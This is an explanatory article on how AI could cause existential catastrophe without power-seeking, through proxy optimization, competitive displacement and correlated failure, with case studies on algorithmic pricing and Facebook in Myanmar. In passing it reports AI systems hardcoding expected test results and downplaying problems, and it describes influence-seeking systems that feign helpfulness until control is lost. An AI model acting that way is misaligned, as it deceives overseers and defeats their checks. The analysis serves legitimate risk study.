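# How AI could cause a catastrophe without strategic awareness or autonomous agency

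## What is a catastrophe without a power-seeking AI?

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a permanent global catastrophe even if no AI system ever acts to take control from people. The better-known worry is that engineers will build a machine more capable than themselves, that its goal will differ from what they intended, and that it will gather power because power helps with almost any goal. In scenarios without such a machine, companies, governments and automated systems each respond to ordinary pressures such as profit targets, competition and the need to save time. Nobody wants the combined result, and people may be unable to undo it.

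### Three properties, and what remains without two of them

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the power-seeking worry into premises and specified which systems it concerns. They have three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system beats the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
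- Agentic planning. The system makes and carries out plans toward objectives on the basis of a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness. That model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would bring about, and the system plans with it.

MuZero, a program that learns a model of chess, Go, shogi or an Atari game and uses it to choose moves, engages in agentic planning. So does the Go program AlphaGo and, as Carlsmith understands it, so do various self-driving cars. Thermostats and forest fires do not, even though a fire brings about the same kind of outcome quite reliably. He left some cases open. AlphaStar follows long, flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, but he could not say whether it represents the distant consequences of its moves. A language model like GPT-3 might plan while it produces text, but writing a business plan on request would not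 show this, because the model need not use that plan to choose its own actions.

Strategic awareness requires more than planning. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board. Carlsmith's rough test is whether a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and whether it uses those predictions when it plans. A system that passes has a reason to seek power whatever its objective, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. He contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup.

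An AI system that lacks planning and strategic awareness can still price loans, route freight or write persuasive messages better than any person, because these tasks don't require it to represent who controls whom. People will install it, connect it to other systems and come to depend on it. If a catastrophe follows, its causes must be the targets people set, competition between the people who use such systems, or faults that the systems share. Carlsmith doubts that such a catastrophe would be existential, because people could contain a system that does not resist them.

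The AI systems of 2026 make plans, whereas in 2021 Carlsmith could describe the AI of the day as lacking agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. Such research involves designing and running experiments, which is one of Carlsmith's examples of work that seems to require planning, or at least to benefit greatly from it.

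The claim is that the pathways to catastrophe would still be open if no AI system ever planned to gain power. It does not assume that AI is too simple to plan. In the scenarios that the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies buy software to manage staff and write code, and this software can plan from the outset. Planning makes it more useful, and so presumably speeds its spread, but Critch attributes the harm to competition between the companies.

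### When a disaster is existential

AI could do enormous damage without causing an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) draws this distinction by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable, meaning that the victims can recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, meaning that the harm kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a genocide is local and terminal. A worldwide recession is global but endurable, and Bostrom put a world war with conventional weapons in the same class because humanity could eventually recover. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They threaten to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently.

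"Intelligent life that began on Earth" could include machines, so that definition might not cover a world in which a flourishing machine civilisation outlives humanity. Carlsmith uses a later definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and most writers on AI also refer to humanity. This human-centred sense is more useful for catastrophes in which machines replace people. It covers both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

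Permanence is hard to establish, and large losses do not establish it. One premise of Carlsmith's argument is that AI systems seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. He needs a separate premise to conclude that nearly everyone is permanently disempowered, and another to count that disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who argues from proxies or competition needs the same extra premises. A costly automated failure is evidence that the mechanism exists, but much weaker evidence that the damage could become irreversible.

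An existential catastrophe might also look nothing like a disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an economy that grows quickly and may leave people no poorer than they are today, while almost all activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. They count this as an enormous loss of potential because people could no longer direct resources to ends they choose. This is partly a value judgement, and someone who cares about living standards but not about who decides how resources are used might find the same outcome acceptable.

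### Three families of pathway

The pathways fall into three families, according to what drives the harm.

The pursuit of proxies is the most familiar of these dangers from ordinary life. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people care about but cannot easily measure, as when a police force wants less crime and counts reported crimes. Any process, human or automated, that selects actions or designs by their scores on some measure may find ways to lower the count without reducing crime. Machine learning makes the search for such ways far more powerful. The fear is that whole institutions will end up making decisions based on their scores after the scores no longer reflect what people wanted.

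Competition can displace people even without a faulty measure. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may be slower and more expensive to run than a rival that lets AI decide, so it either copies the rival or shrinks. Governments competing with each other face a similar choice. Each decision can make sense for whoever makes it, without being intended to remove people from control. Many such decisions across the economy, culture and the state could add up to what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

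A catastrophe could also come from correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once for the same reason. They may run the same model, learn from the same corrupted data or rely on one another's output. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) compares this to a small trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses in a financial market, and to the loss of one power station that spreads through an electrical grid. Markets and grids have usually recovered. In the existential version, a society cannot restart because it has handed so much to automated systems and kept too few people who can do the work without them.

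These families can reinforce one another. Competition pushes firms to do whatever raises their measured results, and it pushes many of them to use the same cheap, capable model.

### The borders with misuse and takeover

A terrorist who uses an obedient AI system to design a pathogen could cause a catastrophe without a power-seeking AI, because the person supplies the plan. Such deliberate misuse is a separate subject, since somebody intends the harm and the natural remedies are to deter that person or deny them access. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, an overview of the ways AI might threaten humanity's future, distinguishes four scenarios: malign AI agents that take control, AI that empowers bad human actors, AI labour that people misdirect, causing destruction nobody wanted, and destructive competition that AI speeds up. The pathways of proxies, displacement and correlated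 failure belong with the last two.

Many people divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing a system or a system malfunctioning. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers risks that arise from how technology changes incentives and institutions, without any single misuse or malfunction. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as their builders intended, but on one prominent but still disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to start and widen the war.

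In their AI example, a state uses AI to get much better at tracking its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival can no longer count on being able to strike back after an attack, so in a crisis it has a reason to escalate early, even if its aims are purely defensive. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for a structural cause by asking whether the level of risk would stay about the same if one person or system had behaved differently. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Real cases usually mix structural causes with accident or misuse. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent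 the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit, so the crash was an accident with a structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structural risk as overlapping with both misuse and accident.

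*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes failure in two parts. In Part I, machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals it can measure, and human reasoning about the future gradually loses its influence on events. Part I falls within the subject because the systems pursue the targets that people gave them, whereas Part II belongs under AI takeover.

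Part II is about influence-seeking systems. Training searches through a vast number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that aims for influence would also score well, because performing well earns a system more responsibility. Such systems would look helpful for as long as that helped them gain influence, and would stop behaving as intended once people could no longer recover control. Part II belongs with the takeover scenarios because these systems use strategic awareness.

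The two kinds of failure are less distinct than the two headings suggest. Christiano writes that there is no sharp line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. The phrase "correlated automation failure" also comes from Part II, where a local shock makes a few automated systems go wrong, the disturbance grows, and more systems fail as conditions move away from those they were trained in. None of those steps requires an influence-seeker. But Christiano distinguishes the event from an ordinary accident because the influence-seekers remain afterwards and people cannot remove them. An account without influence-seekers therefore needs another reason why recovery would fail.

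### How the idea developed

Bostrom described an early version of the displacement story in 2002. He sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs. In his main whimper, machine intelligences and uploaded human minds compete. They could copy themselves almost at once, so selection among them would be much faster than biological evolution. Those that spent resources on "hobbies", his word for activities that people value but that are unprofitable, would fall behind. Unless property rights held almost perfectly, these hobbyists might die out. A society could subsidise the hobbyists, but societies that did not would outcompete it, so the remedy requires all societies to coordinate. In later versions of the story, firms and governments that hesitate to automate face much the same problem.

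The two 2019 essays tied the idea more closely to existing institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about policy and did not describe an extinction scenario. Christiano described a slow loss of control through corporations, police forces and legislatures.

Two years later, Critch supplied the missing scenarios and called what they have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that keeps its course whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if one person wanders off and another takes the lead. In his "Production Web", companies automate until they trade mostly with one another, and they eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. Software replaces managers first in one version of the story and engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate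 to keep up. All three end the same way because each includes competitive pressure to produce.

Critch credits several forerunners, including Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk, the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans, and the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in tightly coupled systems. In the Production Web story, the companies' facilities are "well-defended" by the time people decide to stop them, and Critch does not explain how they came to be defended. If the companies' software arranged the defences to stay in control, the story is closer to one of AI takeover.

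Kasirzadeh proposed an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She was disputing the view that catastrophe is one great event, which Ord had explicitly endorsed when he wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be a decisive moment. She compared the harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but are significant in total. The hypothesis connects the debate about existential risk to harms that researchers usually classify as ethical issues, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. It is also broader than the three families, since it includes some harms that are plain misuse, such as bioterrorism.

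Kulveit and colleagues returned to displacement and said explicitly that it needs no coordinated power-seeking by AI. They applied the word "alignment", which usually describes whether an AI system does what people want, to institutions as well. They argued that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. AI could remove that dependence even if every system did its assigned work.

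## How can pursuing a measurable target do large-scale harm?

A system can do its assigned task well and still cause harm if the task leaves out something people need. Large institutions often define tasks by numbers because managers, voters and training algorithms can all act on them, but a number is usually a proxy for what somebody wanted. This problem existed long before AI, so anyone who thinks AI could turn it into a catastrophe has to explain why AI would make it so much worse and why people would not choose better numbers.

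### From measured goals to lost control

Part I of *What failure looks like* begins with the difference between persuading a voter called Bob to vote for Alice and helping him work out whether he should. A campaign can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whichever works, or it can build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Both methods need only a result that the campaign can measure soon. Success at helping Bob would mean that Alice's election helped to create the society he wants, and nobody can run that experiment a thousand times and keep the best outcome. The helper therefore has to understand the question and have good reasons to expect that the advice will turn out well.

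In Christiano's other examples, trial and error can raise people's reported life satisfaction more easily than it can give them good lives, and can increase their wealth on paper more easily than their effective control over resources. Survey results arrive within weeks, but a person may need decades to judge how a life has gone.

Institutions already tend to pursue goals they can measure. Machine learning would strengthen this tendency because it works by trial and error on a very large scale, which is much less useful for goals that can't be scored. AI could therefore make people better at pursuing both kinds of goal while still shifting the balance towards measurable ones. Human reasoning about the future would lose influence as systems selected in training for their scores made more of the decisions.

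Improving the proxies would then stop serving their purposes. Companies tend to earn a profit by making things people want, so profit is a reasonable measure of their value to consumers. Christiano expects that companies would eventually raise profits mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, and committing extortion and theft. Other measures can improve because people know less about what those measures leave out. A police force under orders to reduce complaints and make people feel secure can do so for a while by policing better, but it can also hide its failures, suppress complaints and intimidate the people who make them. Legislators who need to look as if they are solving problems can make those problems harder for voters to see and tell ever more convincing stories about where the world is going.

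Christiano argues that for some time people would spot these failures, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complex, nobody can work out by reasoning alone which new measure or rule would help, so reformers have to use trial and error, which requires a measure of whether a reform has worked. For example, a government might stop counting complaints and ask an AI system to find the policing rules that most improve the results of a public trust survey, which is another proxy. Christiano thinks large repairs would eventually also meet resistance from the combined effect of millions of optimizers, which are processes that select actions by how well they score on some measure.

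Commenting under the essay as paulfchristiano, he said he wanted to show what failure looks like under something close to business as usual. He left out war and a very sudden jump in AI progress, which would add to the danger, so that readers could separate their doubts about such factors from doubts about whether there is any risk at all.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. Two later papers summarise them: *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

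Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Taller players may be better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. This is the easiest of the four mechanisms to correct, since a statistician can discount a high score according to how unreliable the measure is. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because optimization pushes the system outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation, and the proxy may relate to the goal quite differently there.

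Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models trained against a learned measure of answer quality, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so the measure may come to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a police force that suppresses complaints lowers the number of complaints without reducing crime.

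Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games a measure on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated this as a future possibility because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, AI systems now routinely take actions their developers didn't intend in order to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into their code or playing down problems in their work.

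When a measure stops tracking its goal, optimizing it further may be useless for the goal or may harm it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish these as the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that the outcome depends critically on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often extreme discrepancies occur.

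Whether it helps to pick the highest-scoring plan depends on how likely extreme scoring errors are. Suppose a firm scores a million plans, and each score is the plan's true worth plus an unrelated error. If worth and error follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average reflects true worth, so picking the top-scoring plan still helps. Now suppose a few plans contain bugs that inflate their scores by huge and widely varying amounts. The top-scoring plan will be the one with the biggest bug. On average it will be no better than a plan picked at random, and searching through more plans will only find bigger bugs. Real errors may not be independent of worth, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a version of Goodhart's law that doesn't assume they are.

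### A worked example

Random errors explain how optimization becomes useless. Part I needs optimization to do damage, and a limited budget is enough to produce it.

Suppose a police force has 10 units of staff time. It spends *a* units on work that improves its published crime figures and *b* units on unmeasured work, such as keeping the public's trust. The true value of its work is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before, and doing almost none of either is ruinous. The proxy counts only *a*. At the start the force uses 7 of its 10 units.

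| Stage | *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 3 units idle | 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| Idle time goes to *a* | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 4 units move from *b* to *a* | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Almost everything goes to *a* | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Pursuing the proxy works at first. Raising *a* from 2 to 5 takes nothing from *b* and brings the force to the best result its budget allows. After that, every further gain in *a* reduces *b*, and the true value falls. It drops below its starting level once *a* passes about 8.87, and it has no lower limit as *b* approaches zero. The published figure rises throughout, so anyone watching only that figure would see what looks like success and could not tell when the harm began.

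The damage depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were *a* + *b*, it would rise from 7 to 10 as the force used its idle time, and then stay at 10 however the force divided its time.

### The theorem and its conditions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources restrict which combinations are possible, and every attribute has a lower bound. The person can't describe everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy until it reaches its maximum, or forever if it has none.

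If the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its lower bound. The robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

This need not be a disaster, because the lower bounds may be tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions:

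- Take any level of utility, meaning how good the world is for the person. The set of states that are affordable and at least that good must be compact, which in this setting means that it has a definite boundary and does not stretch on forever. Loosely, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or bad.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough.

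Under these conditions, maximizing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually pushes the person's utility down to any given level, provided that the lower bound of a missing attribute is low enough for that level. This holds whatever method the robot uses. The compactness condition is also necessary, because wherever it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a path along which utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

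They also give a more intuitive condition that guarantees compactness. Divide the benefit of a little more of an attribute by what it costs in resources. This ratio, which they call sensitivity, must never rise as the attribute grows and must shrink towards zero. In addition, benefits and costs must add up separately across attributes, and no attribute may become almost free. The police example has this structure, with sensitivities of 1/*a* and 1/*b*. At *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, a little more of *b* is worth nine times as much as a little more of *a*, yet the proxy still favours *a*. (Strictly speaking, the theorem requires a utility defined for all numbers, and logarithms exist only for positive ones.)

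Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. As the system optimizes the proxy, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. The calculation uses invented numbers, not data from a real platform, so it only demonstrates the mechanism.

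In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that maximizing a proxy drives the missing goods to their minimum, but he argues that compactness is a poor explanation of why that is bad. One problem is that compactness can hold even when maximizing the proxy does more good than harm. Suppose a law stops the police force from cutting *b* below 2. Compactness still holds, and the force ends up at *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, with a true value of 2.77. That is below the best possible 3.22 but above the 2.30 it started with, because the law limits how far *b* can fall.

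Neth also finds compactness too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. The condition fails if there is a worst possible outcome, which human extinction might be. Yet proxies can still go wrong when there is a limit to how bad outcomes can get.

He proposes two other conditions, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Minimal Balance holds if every best attainable state keeps at least one of the missing goods above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot reach the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some missing good is above its minimum today and every attainable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. For the police force, Minimal Balance holds with a legal floor of 2, but Actual Balance holds only if the floor is below about 1.13.

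Actual Balance is the more useful test of Part I because it raises the factual question of whether people now have something that no measure covers and that no gain elsewhere could replace. The ability to understand and direct public affairs is a plausible candidate. Even if it qualifies, the mathematics describes only where the process ends, not how long it takes, and it assumes that nothing else affects the world and that nobody changes the proxy. It also doesn't address whether people could recover afterwards, and a catastrophe is existential only if they could not.

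### When a proxy is safe

The same models show why proxies often serve people well. In the police example, each step of optimization up to *a* = 5 is an improvement. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Neth considers a policy of maximizing a proxy until things get worse and then switching the system off, which requires someone to notice that true value is falling even though they can't measure it directly. The damage may also appear late, or the decline may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster.

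Protecting the goods missing from the proxy is safer, because optimization can then continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every missing attribute constant, each gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. A police force that had to keep *b* at 5 would go straight to the best outcome and stay there. But this requires knowing what to protect, and goods are often missing from a proxy because nobody thought of them or could measure them.

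People can also revise the proxy as they go. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. If it never wastes them, people can choose a proxy made of the attributes that matter most to them at the time, let the robot work briefly, and choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round brings an improvement if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in and some attributes still matter more than others. Neth doubts that anyone could do this in practice. It requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each matters, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

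In Christiano's story, these protections fail. Machine learning optimizes much harder than committees and managers do, and it may change the world faster than people can revise their targets. People in the model also see the true state of the world before they choose the next proxy, but in the story, police and legislatures get better at hiding it.

### Would AI favour measurable goals more than institutions do?

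History gives some reason to doubt that pursuing measurable targets will do large-scale harm. Sceptics think that people usually try new methods widely, notice where the answers are absurd and stop using them there. In the early years of computing, for example, the mathematician George Dantzig used his simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution under many constraints, to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. People have also gone on valuing love, honour and justice, though computers cannot calculate them.

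Dantzig, however, could read the diet plan before following it. Many machine-learning systems have to act on the world to be useful, and their mistakes are subtler than a diet with far too much vinegar. Part I also concerns an economy in which AI does nearly all the work, which has no precedent. These points explain how errors could get past people at first, but not why people would keep using a system once the errors were plain. That depends on how well a society can correct itself.

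A different objection is that Part I singles out measurability without good reason. When Christiano published it in 2019, machine learning was also bad at tasks with little data and at working out causes, and one could just as easily have written a gloomy story about either weakness. Defenders of Part I expected progress to remove most such weaknesses. They thought the problem most likely to remain was getting AI to do what people mean when people can reward only what they measure. The test-gaming that Redwood Research describes is some evidence for their view, since it persists in systems far more capable than those of 2019.

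The hardest objection to Part I is that an AI capable of doing the harm it describes should also be capable of understanding what people wanted. Hiding police failures from journalists and researchers for years takes broad knowledge and long-range planning, and a system with those abilities should understand even a vague instruction such as "reduce crime, and don't cheat".

But a system can understand an instruction without acting on it. Developers choose between systems by their results, and a system that does whatever its evaluators will rate highly can look just as good as one that does what they mean, and may even look better. Sceptics answer that developers can check a finished system with slower and more expensive tests than they could use during training, which the system will not have learned to game. This would help, but developers will also adjust their training until their systems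 pass the slower tests. If they train on human judgements of results after a week, and release only systems whose results still look good after a year, they will have learned little about results after a century. How such systems behave outside the range of their training is an empirical question that the mathematics of proxies does not settle.

Critics also doubt that anyone is under enough pressure to hand decisions over to a crude score. Governments ignore much expert advice on how to raise economic output, and the largest technology companies have enough cash to tolerate inefficiency. This is a fair point about the present. But the scenario in Part I could still happen without fiercer competition if measurable goals became easier to pursue relative to other goals, because the organisations pursuing them would succeed more often and control a growing share of resources. AI will also help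 people find information, translate and do research, which should improve their ability to steer events. But their share of influence could still shrink if automated systems gained more from the same tools.

### Would the result be catastrophic?

In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) pointed out that because AI does not kill everyone in Part I, it describes an existential catastrophe only if a worse world becomes permanent. Clarke added that Christiano had left unclear how likely this was and how bad that world would be. To help explain how likely it was, Clarke suggested five ways a society could become stuck: short-term incentives, lobbying by those who benefit, honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong, dependence on AI after people have lost the necessary skills, and resistance from the AI systems themselves. Resistance from AI systems can bring back the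 power-seeking that Part I was meant to exclude, but Clarke notes that AI limited to narrow, short tasks would probably resist only in small ways, such as by offering better protection to people who withdraw their complaints.

Clarke lists possible outcomes ranging from slow human extinction to lives much better than today's. People might lose all real freedom and spend their time in addictive virtual worlds. Or they might live well, with AI pursuing proxies that earlier generations had corrected often enough to capture most of what people value. Christiano seems to have imagined something in between, where people are better off than now but their values are only one of many influences on the future. Clarke could not see why this was the most likely outcome. As with gradual disempowerment, whether this outcome would count as an existential catastrophe is partly a value judgement.

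Donald Hobson, a commenter on Clarke's essay, thought even this was too optimistic. He argued that most simple goals, if pursued hard enough, are best served by a world without people, because people are a very particular arrangement of matter that no crude measure would preserve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result, that the goods left out of the proxy end up at their minimum, is consistent with his argument. But the result applies to a system that can reach the maximum of its proxy, and an automated police department with a limited budget and rivals for resources may never get close to that maximum.

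Clarke compared two cases in which people already pursue measurable targets. CompStat, a system that many American police departments use to track crime and police activity, may have done more harm than good. The pressure on academics to publish has some bad effects, but much valuable research continues, and no replacement is obviously better. Clarke suspected that AI would do worse than such institutions because it may lack their safeguards, such as checks and balances and common sense. Machine-learning systems are also hard to interpret, whereas most institutions are transparent enough for people to catch those who tamper with the figures.

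Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disputed the comparison. He argued that if AI systems replace individual employees, people should be able to inspect them at least as well as they can inspect a human brain, and the institution around them would stay about as transparent as before. Another commenter answered that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because one can ask the editor. Shah agreed that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution was, but he thought that by then it would probably be too late to prevent the failure.

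## What harm have metric-driven systems already done?

Real systems work among rivals, customers and courts that can interfere with them, unlike the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Critics blame four kinds of system for harm done while pursuing a numerical target: pricing software, the algorithms that rank posts on social media, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts, and language models trained to win approval. None of these systems had to plan to gain power. The evidence that they caused the harm varies widely in strength, and it is weakest for the worst outcome, the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

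### Pricing algorithms

Firms set pricing software to increase profit, and sellers can earn more by all keeping their prices high. Competition law typically looks for an explicit agreement between sellers, but software might keep prices high without one.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with two simulated sellers of similar products. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of last period's two prices and the price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 3,375 entries. Each one estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates one entry:

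new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The program begins by choosing prices at random and gradually settles on those with the highest estimates. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude or described the market to them.

The pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. Their profits ended between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the settings, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a monopoly. If one seller cut its price, the other did too, and both then raised their prices again over several periods. This threat of retaliation seems to have kept prices high. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight on future profit to 0.35, so that later retaliation mattered little, profits on the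 same scale fell from above 0.8 to 0.16.

At middling settings, the sellers needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. How high prices end up also depends on the market and the learning rule. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the cheaper seller takes every customer. They paired seven standard learning programs in all possible ways, and most pairs ended near the competitive price.

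The best evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to the oil price and the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks, a method that two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe in an earlier summary with the same title. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

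Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so Assad and colleagues used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, and found the increase only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The increase was then almost 40% relative to areas where none did. Where all had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

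This is good evidence that the software raised margins. It is also fairly good evidence that it did so by weakening competition, since better forecasts of demand should have helped isolated stations too. It is weaker evidence that separate algorithms learned to collude, because neighbouring stations may have used the same program. The method would also give misleading results if head offices changed something else at the same time. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence that any of the firms had behaved anticompetitively.

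The harm probably began in mid-2017. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, discussed collusion by algorithm but wanted more evidence before recommending a change in the law. No remedy has clearly ended the problem. After war in Iran pushed up fuel prices in 2026, Germany limited stations to one price increase a day, at noon, from 1 April. The rule was meant to make prices more transparent and reduce short-term spikes, and did not single out algorithms. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared the two weeks before the rule with the two weeks after and found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. The study had no unaffected stations for comparison, and the effect was already fading. Still, a rule that makes rivals' prices easier to predict may make it easier for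 them to keep prices high together.

The case of RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, involves more direct coordination. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords and included features that limited rent cuts. Tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits by 2023. The department proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old. The country's largest landlord agreed to pay $50 million to settle a class action, Fortune (2025) reported, though a settlement does not measure how much tenants overpaid.

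### Engagement ranking

Facebook's ranking system favoured posts that would keep people engaged, because engagement brings advertising revenue. *Poison If You Don't Know How to Use It* (Whitten-Woodring, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that internet access in Myanmar rose from less than 1% in 2001 to more than 30% in 2018, and that 40% of those with access named Facebook as their primary source of news. In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. They forced more than 700,000 people across the border, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook contributed to abuses against Myanmar's Rohingya*.

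Hatred of the Rohingya spread on Facebook, but how much the algorithm contributed is disputed. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* concludes that the algorithm actively promoted content that incited violence. Fortune (2022) reported that the company, now called Meta, had for years described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused.

Statistical evidence does not settle whether Amnesty's charge is correct. The economist Tuuli Tähtinen used mobile phone coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook and found no general link between access and conflict in Myanmar, though there was suggestive evidence of a link in the Rohingya crisis. Researchers writing for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, found that Facebook users in Myanmar were less intolerant than people who were offline, but people who went online early may already have been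 more tolerant. Both comparisons also concern access to Facebook as a whole, while Amnesty's charge is about the order in which Facebook showed posts. To test that charge, researchers would need to compare people in Myanmar who saw differently ranked feeds.

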